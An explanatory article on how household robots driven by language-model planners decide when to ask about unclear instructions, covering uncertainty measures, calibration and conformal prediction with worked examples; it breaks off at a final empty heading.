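# How household robots decide when to ask about an unclear instruction

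## What an instruction leaves open

A household robot told to "put the dishes away" in a kitchen it has never seen lacks most of the information it needs. The plates on the drying rack probably count as dishes. A pan soaking in the sink may not, and the bowl of fruit on the counter almost certainly does not. The instruction also leaves open which cupboard holds the glasses, whether the good plates go on the upper shelf, and whether the mug with the chipped rim goes back on its hook or into the bin. The person who gave the instruction left this out because anyone who lives in the house already knows it.

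Since the early 2010s, researchers in human-robot interaction have worked on one remedy, having the robot ask a *clarifying question* to find out which of several readings of an instruction the user meant. People also ask each other such questions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen instructions for testing robots, cites figures showing that clarification makes up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which someone follows instructions. But a robot that asks about every plate saves its owner very little work, so it has to decide which omissions to ask about and which to resolve alone.

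### Four kinds of gap

Sometimes the robot does not know which object the user means. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household task built around this case. The user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", and the robot searches the home and finds two red cups, a white one and two green ones. The user has one particular green cup in mind, so there is a right answer, but a single question about colour would still leave two candidates.

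An instruction can be unclear about where an object is, as well as which object is meant. In *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024) showed ten people one video walk-through of a cluttered home, then had each of them tell a robot, from memory, to fetch eight objects. Of the 80 instructions, only 29 gave the correct room and location. Another 22 were ambiguous ("it's on a shelf", in a home with shelves in several rooms), 16 named the wrong place and 13 named no place. People know their own homes better than one they have seen once on video, so unclear and wrong instructions are probably less common in daily life. But the researchers designed the study to imitate a fairly common situation, in which someone has forgotten where they left a mug and wants the robot to find it.

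An instruction can also leave open what the user prefers. The robot can see the bowls clearly and still not know whether they belong beside the stove or in the dining room. This is an *underdetermined preference*, a wish that the instruction and the visible scene do not settle, so that several actions fit the words equally well. The chipped mug is another example, since some households throw such mugs out and others keep them for pencils. The user may not have decided until someone asks.

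A robot should be able to fill other gaps using common sense and basic safety, without help from the user. A user who asks for toast doesn't mention the toaster, one who asks for salad doesn't mention washing the vegetables, and one who says "put the dishes away" doesn't add that the greasy plate needs washing first. A robot may well be unsure on such points, but then it lacks general knowledge that the user could reasonably expect it to have.

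Finally, an instruction leaves open whether the robot can carry it out. The right shelf may be out of its reach, or the cupboard may have a child lock that its gripper cannot work. A more detailed description of the shelf would not help the robot reach it. Some planners allow for such limits by lowering the score of any step that involves an object missing from the scene, or that a language model judges impossible or unsafe.

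### Why only some gaps call for a question

A useful test of whether the robot should ask is whether the answer varies from home to home. Families keep their bowls in different places, so general knowledge can't tell the robot where this family keeps them. Whether a metal bowl belongs in a microwave doesn't depend on the household, so a robot that asks about it is relying on the user for general knowledge it should already have.

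Ivanova and colleagues draw the same line and base it on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. On that account, someone who asks for a salad without mentioning washing wants the vegetables washed, and anyone who prefers them unwashed should say so. The researchers therefore expect a good robot to ask whenever the answer depends on personal preference, but to ask about common sense only about as often as a person would. They are more tolerant of questions about safety, where a wrong choice can hurt someone or damage the robot and an obvious question is less of a nuisance.

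In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) use the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" with a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and they want the robot to ask which bowl the user means. Common sense would rule out the metal bowl, leaving only the plastic one. But if last night's soup is in the metal bowl, the user probably means that one, and the helpful response is to point out the problem and offer to move the soup. So a robot can know not to microwave the metal bowl and still not know which bowl the user meant.

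Ability also overlaps with preference. When a robot says "I can't reach the top shelf," it is reporting a fact, and it would gain nothing by phrasing this as a question. But it does need to ask "Where should these go instead?", because its limited reach creates a choice the user never had to make before.

What the user said earlier can also clarify an instruction. Ivanova and colleagues point out that "Put the cup on the kitchen table" is clear if it comes right after "Bring me the ceramic cup", however many cups are in the room. They leave earlier conversation out of their test instructions so that the ambiguous ones stay ambiguous. A robot that has worked for a family for a month should find fewer instructions unclear than those tests suggest.

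### What the planner takes in and gives out

In many recent research systems, a *language-model planner* has to deal with these gaps. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. In a planner, such a model (or one that also takes images) uses the instruction and a description of the scene to pick the robot's next step. Other software turns each step into motion.

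In a simple version of this arrangement, by Ren and colleagues, the planner is a language model that receives a block of text with three parts: what the robot observes, such as a list of objects from a vision program; the user's instruction; and a few examples of possible steps in other scenes. The model writes four candidate next steps, such as "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". The system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and has the model choose among the five as in a multiple-choice question. This produces a *confidence score* for each candidate, a number usually between 0 and 1 that may or may not match how often that candidate is right. A statistical filter then removes the unlikely candidates. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user to pick.

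Such a planner works only with what the text contains. If the vision program lists "mug, mug, bowl, plate" and leaves out the chip in the rim, the planner has no basis for considering the bin, and its confidence in "put the mug in the cupboard" may be high because of that omission. Ramrakhya and colleagues criticise earlier systems for assuming a complete and error-free description of the room. Their own planner uses the instruction, the camera images so far, the robot's past actions and any answers the user has given. At each step it outputs either one of 116 ready-made skills, such as `pick(apple)`, `place(sink)` or `navigate(coffee table)`, or a question in plain language, such as `ask_question("Do you want the red cup?")`.

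Planners can use more than the current scene. The planner in *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) also receives a description of the robot's capabilities and a record of what the user has recently done, where, and who they were talking to. It returns several candidate tasks, each worded as an offer ("Do you want me to bring you a cup?") and scored for how well it fits the situation.

### Guess, look, ask, or accept correction

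When an instruction leaves something unclear, a robot can act on its best guess, look for evidence in the room, ask the user, or act and let the user correct it.

Guessing makes sense when one option is far more likely than the others, or when a mistake is easy to undo. If a robot puts a bowl in the wrong cupboard, its owner can find it after a minute of searching, but a mug put in the bin may be gone by the time anyone misses it. A robot that is equally unsure about both can therefore be justified in guessing where the bowl goes, but not in guessing whether to throw away the mug.

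Looking around is often the easiest way for a robot to learn a preference. If it opens a cupboard and finds six bowls with the same pattern as the one in its gripper, it doesn't need to ask where the bowls go. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' (2026) *HomeBody*, a demonstration by researchers at Stanford and Caltech, a user asks a humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" while the medicine is out of view. GPT Astra, the OpenAI model that directs the robot, finds it with the help of images the robot stored earlier. A robot can also learn by watching the user over time. Aliasghari and Nejat's robot compares the tasks people do for themselves with those they hand over. When a university receptionist told it to "assist the student", it suggested escorting the student to the washroom, because the receptionist had tended to ask for help with jobs that involved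 walking. However, looking around does not always reduce the number of questions. In the cup task, the robot discovers the problem only when it finds the second cup.

Asking can give a robot information it couldn't find by searching the cupboards, but it takes the user's time and attention. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) states the usual rule that the robot asks only if the expected benefit of the information outweighs the burden of interrupting. Decision theorists call that expected benefit the value of information.

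When a robot acts first and accepts correction, the user doesn't have to answer a question but does have to notice any mistake and be right about it. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers a case where the user may be wrong. A simulated robot has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person tells it that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot has no evidence either way. It can believe the person, ignore them, ask again, or go and check. Believing and ignoring each have an expected loss of 0.5, because each is wrong half the time. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for checking, so the robot checks. It opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, and rejects the correction.

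The researchers chose these penalties themselves, and the robot would have asked if they had set a higher penalty for walking to the cabinet than for talking. They also ran everything in a text-only simulation with no human participants. In the simulation, opening a cabinet gives the robot a complete and accurate list of its contents, whereas a real camera can miss a saltshaker behind a plate. The worry about mistaken corrections is still reasonable, because a fifth of the instructions that Dogan and colleagues collected named the wrong place.

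### Robots that asked before language models

Robots were choosing their questions by calculation long before language models did the planning. Tellex, Thaker and colleagues (2012), in *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, estimated how unsure a robot was about what each phrase of a command referred to in its surroundings, and had the robot ask about the parts it was least sure of. By 2013 robots were picking the question with the largest expected drop in entropy, a measure of how widely the robot's belief spreads over the possible meanings. If a bowl could belong in any of eight cupboards, all equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. Asking "Is it on the left side of the kitchen?" cuts the eight to four whatever the answer, a gain of 1 bit. Asking "Is it the one above the sink?" will usually eliminate only one cupboard, and gains about 0.54 bits on average. The robot in *Improving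 Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019) applied the idea to whole commands. It kept separate probabilities for the action, object, recipient, starting place and destination, and asked the question it expected to be most informative. The method is still in use, although *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that the question that divides the candidates best is not necessarily easy for people to answer.

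### Home robots in 2026

Public accounts of the home robots now on sale or in trials do not document how they handle unclear requests. The product page for 1X's *NEO*, a humanoid on pre-order in the United States, lists "Put Away Dishes" as an autonomous chore. Owners can schedule remote guidance from a company employee for chores NEO has not learned, but the page does not cover ambiguous instructions for familiar chores. At Tau Robotics, which is running a cleaning pilot in San Francisco, a person often makes the decision. Chief executive Alexander Koch told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot does not know where to vacuum and that humans mostly direct it. Figure tested its humanoid on three set tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes and claims that it completed 56% of them in full. According to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, that figure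 has had no independent peer review. The report does not mention the robot asking residents any questions.

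## How a planner measures its own uncertainty

A language model has no built-in measure of its own uncertainty, so researchers derive a confidence score from its output. They can use the probability the model assigns to the plan it writes, rephrase the choice as a multiple-choice question, ask the same question many times and compare the answers, or ask the model whether it is certain. These signals fail in different ways, and a robot that relies on a poor one will either ask its owner unnecessary questions or make mistakes, such as putting a mug in the wrong place.

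### The probability of a written plan

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a plan's tokens gives the probability of the whole plan:

p(plan) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × … × p(token k, given all earlier tokens)

The product of a plan's token probabilities tends to shrink as the plan gets longer, because no factor is larger than 1. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a plan of six tokens scores 0.53 and a plan of twelve scores 0.28, even if both are sensible. A vague plan such as "put the mug in the cupboard" can therefore score higher than "put the mug in the cupboard to the left of the kettle" just because it is shorter. The model also splits its probability between different wordings of the same action, such as "open the top drawer and put the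 sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it", which lowers the score of each.

The obvious way to correct for plan length is to average over the tokens instead of multiplying. Ren and colleagues compared both sentence scores with a multiple-choice score for the same candidate plans on simulated tabletop tasks, tuning all three to a target of 85% success. The plans varied most in length when instructions were vague about number ("a few blocks"). In those cases, the robot asked every time with either sentence score and 79% of the time with multiple choice. Lengths varied least when the vague part was a name, such as "receptacle" for a bowl. There, the robot asked in 32% of cases with the raw product, 36% with the average and 18% with multiple choice. Averaging didn't reduce how often the robot asked in either case, so length can't be the whole problem. The researchers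 suggest that the multiple-choice format also gets more accurate confidence from the model.

### Scoring the options as multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids the length problem because every answer is a single letter. The software shuffles the planner's four candidate steps together with "an option not listed here", labels them A to E, and asks the model to reply with one letter. Each option's score is the probability the model assigns to its letter as the next token.

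Suppose a robot has a clean mug and a clean plate to put away, and its planner scores five options for each (the scores here are invented). For the mug, the cupboard by the kettle scores 0.48, the open shelf 0.34, and the other three options 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02. For the plate, the best option scores 0.81 and the rest 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. The gap between the top two options is 0.14 for the mug and 0.69 for the plate. Entropy, which uses all five scores, is about 1.72 bits for the mug and 0.98 for the plate. The mug is the better candidate for a question by both measures, but neither provides a threshold for when the robot should ask.

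The scores can also depend on which letter labels each option. Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E over A and B. If the cupboard were option A and the shelf option D, this bias could put the shelf ahead. Shuffling the options stops the bias from favouring the same kind of option every time, but it doesn't correct the score for this mug. Averaging the scores over several orders would reduce the bias but require more calls to the model. On a set of kitchen instructions, the robot needed help 86% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2, though other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. These measurements date from 2023, and newer models may favour other letters or none.

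A harder problem is that the model can put nearly all its probability on one answer option even when the instruction is ambiguous. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) report this in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, where a robot arm had to "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". Their system generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, describes the outcomes in words and has a model choose between the descriptions. When every generated movement put the block in the right-hand hole, the model strongly favoured that outcome and gave too little probability to "none of the above", failing to account for the possibility that the user was left-handed.

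Many current models also don't provide the letter probabilities. Derner (2026) tested three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B) for *CATWAY*, a method for deciding whether a robot should carry out, question or refuse an instruction. Each ran with and without a short reasoning step, and only Gemma without reasoning returned usable token probabilities. Yuan and colleagues used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash to describe the predicted outcomes, but chose between them with the older Gemini 2.0 Flash because it provides the probabilities. A planner built on a model that doesn't provide them needs a measure of uncertainty that uses only the model's text output.

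### Asking the same thing many times

When a model's probabilities aren't available, a program can collect several answers from it and check whether they agree. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) collected 15 answers for each command. Each query included a different random selection of worked examples and listed the objects in a different order. Such details easily influence language models, so the researchers expected the answer to an unclear command to vary across queries and the answer to a clear one to stay the same.

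In the paper's worked example, the command is "pick a block" and the scene has a red, a yellow and a blue block. Three queries return yellow, red and blue. The program converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, with similarly used words getting vectors that are close together. It then measures the distance between each pair of vectors. The distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, and the uncertainty score is their average, about 2.2. If all three answers had been "yellow block", the score would have been 0.

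A command counts as unclear if its uncertainty score passes a threshold. Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for commands known to be clear, so about one in five clear commands will also be treated as unclear. For each command above the threshold, the program asks the model whether this robot could do the task. If so, the robot asks a clarifying question; otherwise, the program marks the command as infeasible. The second step matters because a cooking robot could respond to "he looks tired, can you help him?" by making coffee, while a cleaning robot could do nothing useful.

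Park and colleagues tested the score on 5,222 commands, most of them written by a language model and checked by people. They measured how often a randomly chosen unclear command scored higher than a randomly chosen clear one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, CLARA's fifteen queries gave almost no improvement, reaching 0.870 compared with 0.867 for a length-corrected measure built from token probabilities. But CLARA also worked with the GPT-3.5 chat model, which did not provide token probabilities. It scored 0.710 there, compared with 0.628 for a simpler comparison of sampled answers. In a simulated tabletop task, varying the examples and the object order raised the InstructGPT result from 0.762 to 0.864. With Meta's LLaMA on the same task, CLARA scored 0.602, while plain token entropy scored 0.725.

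Samples can agree because the model favors certain answers, so their agreement may reveal little about what the user wants. Given "Cook something delicious for me", CLARA's cooking robot chose bacon and then bread. The samples varied too little to reach the threshold, so the robot would have started cooking without asking a question. Measuring variation by the distance between words probably adds other errors. "Left cupboard" and "right cupboard" are close together as words, but the difference matters to someone looking for a mug.

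Sometimes the samples don't vary at all. Derner had each model classify an instruction ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and estimated the probability of each class as

(n + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

where n is the number of votes for that class and ν is a small allowance for classes that got none. If all ten votes are for "clear", the estimate is 0.97 with ν at 0.1 and 0.875 with ν at 0.5. Every instruction with a unanimous vote gets the same number, whether it is plain or borderline. Under the penalties Derner set for different mistakes, the robot acts on ten "clear" votes only if ν is below 5/12. Derner fitted ν to labelled examples, and for two of the six model configurations a robot that relied on the vote alone never carried out a single clear instruction.

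Ren and colleagues found a related failure when they queried a model 20 times with different worked examples and used each option's share of the votes as its score. In some scenes, none of the 20 answers was the right option, so that option scored zero. A robot that asks the user to choose among only the options that received votes would then leave out the one the user wants. The method also took 20 times as much computing as a single multiple-choice query.

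### Asking the model outright

The easiest method to set up is to ask the model directly whether it is certain. Ren and colleagues had a model write its next step and then label it "Certain" or "Uncertain". This did reasonably well at some levels of success, but an owner who wants fewer mistakes can't adjust the label to make the robot ask a little more often.

The household robot in *Take That for Me* (Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) also has no set level of doubt at which it should ask. When a user says "Bring me that cup", three programs estimate how likely each object is to be the target from the description, the word "that" and the direction in which the user is pointing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, receives pictures and probabilities for the five most likely objects, then either names the target or asks one question. If the answer doesn't make clear which object the user meant, the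 robot takes the most likely one.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number brings the adjustment back. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of asking, using the kitchen and tabletop tasks that Ren and colleagues devised. The kitchen tests used Llama 3.3 70B, and the tabletop tests used a smaller Llama model. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's confidence and the robot's success, where 1 would mean that confidence ranks the plans perfectly and 0 that it doesn't help predict success.

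| Signal | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.221 | 0.328 |
| Model reasons step by step, then states its confidence | 0.247 | 0.312 |
| Model judges its own answer in a separate chat | 0.111 | 0.282 |
| Probability of the top letter in multiple choice | 0.336 | 0.302 |
| Model judges whether the instruction is ambiguous | 0.433 | not tested |

In the kitchen, the model's yes or no answer to a question about the instruction predicted success better than any of the confidence figures. The question, used for the last row, was whether the description contains enough information to infer which object and which location the user means. The answer can't rank cases within the yes group or the no group, though, and the letter score was slightly ahead (0.395 against 0.371) on a second measure, how success rises as the robot gets more help. On the tabletop, stated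 confidence did a little better than the letter score, and none of these signals has been the best on every task so far.

Having a model reason before it answers does not reliably improve its uncertainty estimates. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, and that when it reasoned step by step first, it often treated clear instructions as ambiguous. Some versions of their system then asked for clarification on nearly every instruction, although more reasoning effort can also make a model ask less.

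*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review and experimental study, concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence, but that combining sampling with stated confidence can help. Derner's method similarly combines the ten votes with the model's own ratings, from 0 to 1, for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A regression fitted on 432 labelled household instructions then converts the votes and ratings into probabilities. Unanimous votes can therefore lead to different decisions, because the ratings can still differ.

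On new household instructions, the combination's average penalty for wrong decisions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches, including a prompt that just tells the model to answer execute, ask or refuse. In two unfamiliar robot settings, its advantage was statistically significant in only 9 of 18 comparisons. The simpler approaches had no labelled examples to learn from, and Derner drew up the list of candidate methods after seeing test results, so the household figure may make the combination look better than it is. The combination also needs eleven model outputs per decision, while a prompt needs one.

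### Why 0.81 may not mean 81%

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the robot is right, so that 81% of the actions scoring 0.81 are correct. None of these signals is guaranteed to be calibrated. The 0.81 for the plate reflects how strongly the model's training favours that answer after that prompt. It doesn't measure where people usually keep their plates, or where plates belong in this kitchen. Missing information can also raise a score, as it did when the scene description omitted the chip in the mug.

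*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an argument that training a model on human ratings of its answers encourages overconfidence, because it penalises expressions of doubt. It also cites a finding that, in models trained this way, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities, particularly on multiple-choice questions. So even when a planner can read the probabilities a model assigns to the letters of the answer options, it may do better to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

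The tests by Yin and colleagues and by Park and colleagues measure how well a signal sorts cases, but a signal can sort well and still be badly calibrated, meaning its scores don't match how often the actions are right. Suppose that actions scoring 0.81 are right 60% of the time and actions scoring 0.48 are right 35% of the time. The plate, at 0.81, is still the safer choice, but a robot that treats the scores as probabilities will expect about one mistake in five with plates when the actual rate is two in five.

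One standard correction, temperature scaling, raises every score to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T at 2, the plate's 0.81 falls to 0.53 and the mug's 0.48 to 0.35. Engineers choose T using a *calibration set*, a collection of past situations with known correct answers. The correction never changes the order of the options, so a model that scores the wrong cupboard highest will still do so. It may also make calibration worse when applied outside the domain it was fitted in. Derner cites a study in which corrections of this general kind did so in about a third of cases.

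### Doubt about the world and doubt about the user

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't show who or what could resolve the robot's uncertainty. A planner may be uncertain whether a mug will fit under a shelf, which a better camera, a better model or a quick measurement would settle. It may also be uncertain where the mug belongs, because some households keep mugs by the kettle and others keep them on display. A better model wouldn't remove that uncertainty in an unfamiliar kitchen. If households are evenly split between the two places, the correct score for each is 0.5, and a model that reports 0.95 is overconfident. Only the user can settle the question unless the cupboards hold a clue.

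Researchers classify uncertainty in different ways. Yin and colleagues separate "epistemic" uncertainty, which covers both unfamiliar tasks and unclear instructions, from "intrinsic" uncertainty, the chance that the plan will fail anyway. Their epistemic category combines gaps in the robot's knowledge with gaps in the user's instruction, although only an unclear instruction calls for a question to the user. CLARA can confuse the two. If the robot needs an object it hasn't seen yet, CLARA mistakes the resulting uncertainty for an ambiguous command and asks the user, when the robot could have looked for the object.

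Yuan and colleagues separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about which option would satisfy it. Their system asks the model to list what the user might want, with a probability for each wish, and then to score the options as if each wish were the true one. To get an option's final score, the system multiplies its score under each wish by that wish's probability and adds the results. In one simulated and two physical tasks, this method balanced catching the right option against asking too often better than stated probabilities did, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Each comparison used about 40 test cases.

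The invented mug scores can be broken down in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the user wants mugs near the kettle and 0.4 that the user wants them on show. Suppose also that the cupboard scores 0.8 under the first wish and 0 under the second, while the open shelf scores 0 under the first and 0.85 under the second. The totals are then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the cupboard and 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 for the shelf, the same as before. If the robot asks and the user says "near the kettle", the cupboard's score rises from 0.48 to 0.8. The remaining 0.2 might be doubt about whether the cupboard has room, which the robot can check by opening the door. But the list of wishes comes from the same model as the scores, so a household's wish to keep its old mugs for pencils gets no probability unless the model happens to list it.

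## Conformal prediction as a rule for asking

A planner that has scored five places for a mug still needs a rule for when the scores are too close to act on. A cut-off picked by hand, such as 0.5, may suit one model but make another ask constantly or hardly ever, because a model's confidence scores may not match how often its actions are right. *Conformal prediction* sets the cut-off using past situations with known correct answers. It turns the planner's scores into a *prediction set*, a list of options that contains the right one at a rate the engineer chooses in advance, such as 80% or 90%. The set's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the right option.

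Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have widely adopted it only in the last ten years or so, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Ren and colleagues believe they were the first to use it for robots that plan in language. Their system, KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"), uses it as the statistical filter at the end of a multiple-choice planner.

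### Setting the cut-off

For a single decision, KnowNo works as follows.

1. The engineer collects N situations like those the robot will meet, each with a scene, an instruction and a list of options, and marks the right option in each. These form the calibration set.
2. The planner scores the options in every situation. The *nonconformity score* of a situation is 1 minus the planner's confidence in the right option. If the planner gave the right cupboard 0.9, the nonconformity score is 0.1, and if it gave the right cupboard only 0.05, the score is 0.95.
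3. The engineer chooses ε, the share of failures the owner will tolerate, and sorts the N nonconformity scores from smallest to largest. The score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ is q, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the planner's confidence is at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the user the remaining options and asks for a choice.

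"An option not listed here" can be in the prediction set like any other option, and a user who picks it then tells the robot what to do. If the right answer isn't among the options shown, the user stops the robot, and the attempt counts as a failure.

Suppose an engineer has labelled 19 situations in which a robot puts something away, and the nonconformity scores (invented, like the scores for the mug and the plate) come out as

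0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.79, 0.90, 0.96.

An owner who accepts one failure in five sets ε at 0.2. The rank is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the 16th score is 0.70, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. For the mug, the cupboard (0.48) and the open shelf (0.34) both pass, so the robot asks. For the plate, only the best option (0.81) passes, so the robot puts the plate away. If the owner accepts only one failure in ten, the robot uses the 18th score, 0.90, and the cut-off falls to 0.10. The plate's second option (0.12) then passes, so the robot asks about the plate too.

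| Tolerated failures (ε) | Rank | q | Cut-off | Mug | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 | no option left | one option, acts |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.30 | two options, asks | one option, acts |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.10 | three options, asks | two options, asks |

As the top row shows, a lax target can set the cut-off so high that nothing passes it, leaving the robot with an empty list. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, suggest either filling the empty list with the single best guess or lowering the cut-off until no situation produces an empty list. The problem should seldom come up with household chores, because few owners would accept a robot that fails half the time.

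Stricter targets need larger calibration sets. With 19 labelled situations and ε at 0.04, the formula selects the 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. A target of 99% requires at least 99 labelled situations before the robot can act alone on anything.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is a short counting argument. The new situation also has a nonconformity score, but the robot can't compute it without knowing the right option. The robot keeps the right option exactly when this score is at most q.

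If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its hidden score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores, leaving ties aside. It is no larger than the 16th smallest old score when it is among the 16 smallest of the 20. The chance of that is 16/20, or 80%, which is the coverage the owner asked for.

With N situations, the same argument gives a coverage of ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / (N + 1). Because of the rounding up, this is never below 1 − ε, and it exceeds 1 − ε by less than 1/(N + 1). The "+ 1" accounts for the new situation, and without it coverage could fall below 1 − ε. For example, with 20 labelled situations and a target of 80%, omitting it gives rank 16, and the 16th score covers only 16/21 of new cases, or 76%. The correct formula gives rank 17 and a coverage of 81%.

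*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that conformal prediction works without any assumptions about the model and with minimal ones about the data. It still works with a poor model, but the robot asks more. If a planner gives each of five options a probability of 0.2 whatever the instruction, every nonconformity score is 0.8 and the cut-off is 0.2, so all five options pass and the robot asks about everything. The list always includes the right option but doesn't help the robot choose. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, make the same point about scores that are pure noise. The sets then hold a random selection of options, just large enough to reach the target.

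The same thing can happen with a real model. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to steer a simulated robot around a grid, with six possible actions at each step. The untrained model assigned high confidence to a wrong action at every step, so the calibrated cut-off fell until all six actions passed it. Coverage was 100%, but the robot asked for help at every step. After ordinary training on the task, the robot asked at 12.7% of steps under the same rule. Training that also penalised extra options reduced this to 9.7%. Both trained versions had 98.7% coverage, above the 95% target.

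Coverage only concerns whether the right option is in the set. For the robot to complete the task, the user must also pick correctly, the scene description must include the relevant objects, and the robot must be physically able to carry out the plan. New situations must also resemble the calibration set. Under these conditions, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set, so its success rate is at least 1 − ε.

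### One calibration set for many decisions

The 80% in the example is an average over both the 19 situations the engineer happened to collect and the new situation the robot happens to meet. A household robot would probably go through calibration once and then use the same cut-off for months. If the engineer happened to collect easy situations, q is small, the cut-off is high, and the robot asks too rarely for as long as it uses that cut-off.

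Vovk showed that coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are N + 1 − v and v, where v is (N + 1)ε rounded down. For 19 situations and ε at 0.2, the parameters are 16 and 4. The average coverage is then 80%, but about 13% of calibration sets would leave the robot with coverage below 70%. More data narrows the spread, so with 1,000 situations and a 90% target, coverage usually lands between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend using roughly 1,000 situations.

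Ren and colleagues used 400 situations and compensated by calibrating with a stricter error rate than the one they wanted, chosen so that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the real target. For a target of 85% success, the Beta formula gives an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%. The cut-off then comes from the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st, which the basic formula would use. The robot asks somewhat more often, but the guarantee now applies to the specific cut-off it uses.

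Labelling 400 situations took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. The researchers imagine a future robot collecting its examples at home, with its owner explaining what they meant each time. Four hundred explanations is a lot to ask of someone who bought the robot to save work. A manufacturer could collect them from many homes instead, but the robot might then be calibrated for an average household that doesn't match any real one.

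### Tasks with several steps

Putting the dishes away takes many decisions, and the whole job is less reliable than each decision. If ten decisions each had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole job would succeed only about 35% of the time. The decisions also aren't independent. Once the robot has put a bowl on a shelf, it has to describe a different scene for the next step. The steps are therefore not interchangeable draws from one source, and the argument about equal ranks doesn't apply to them.

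KnowNo avoids this problem by treating a whole task as one item in the calibration set. As the planner goes through the correct sequence of steps, the software records the planner's confidence in the right option at each step and keeps only the lowest. If the confidence is 0.81 for the plate, 0.66 for a bowl and 0.48 for the mug, the confidence for the task is 0.48 and its nonconformity score is 0.52. The engineer ranks the task scores and reads off q as before.

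In the kitchen, the robot applies the resulting cut-off at each step, without needing to know the later steps. Calibration ensures that the right option with the lowest confidence passes the cut-off in at least 1 − ε of tasks, and whenever it passes, the right options at the other steps do too.

The guarantee holds even though the calibration sequences contain only correct actions. As long as the right option is in the set, the robot takes it, either on its own or after the user picks it, and so stays in the kind of situation it was calibrated for. A mistake could leave the robot in a scene unlike any in the calibration sequences, but this happens only when the right option is missing from the set, and that task already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

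This makes the robot ask more questions during long tasks. The lowest of twenty confidence scores is generally lower than the lowest of three, so the cut-off drops and more options pass it at every step, including the easy steps.

Other systems calibrate on complete tasks without using the lowest score. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) describes one that adjusts a few settings and tests them statistically on whole sequences, aiming to keep risk below a limit while asking for as little help as possible. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a similar method for models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. It bases the threshold for requesting help on whether full runs succeed or fail, so a small doubt early on counts only if it affects the outcome.

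### When more than one answer will do

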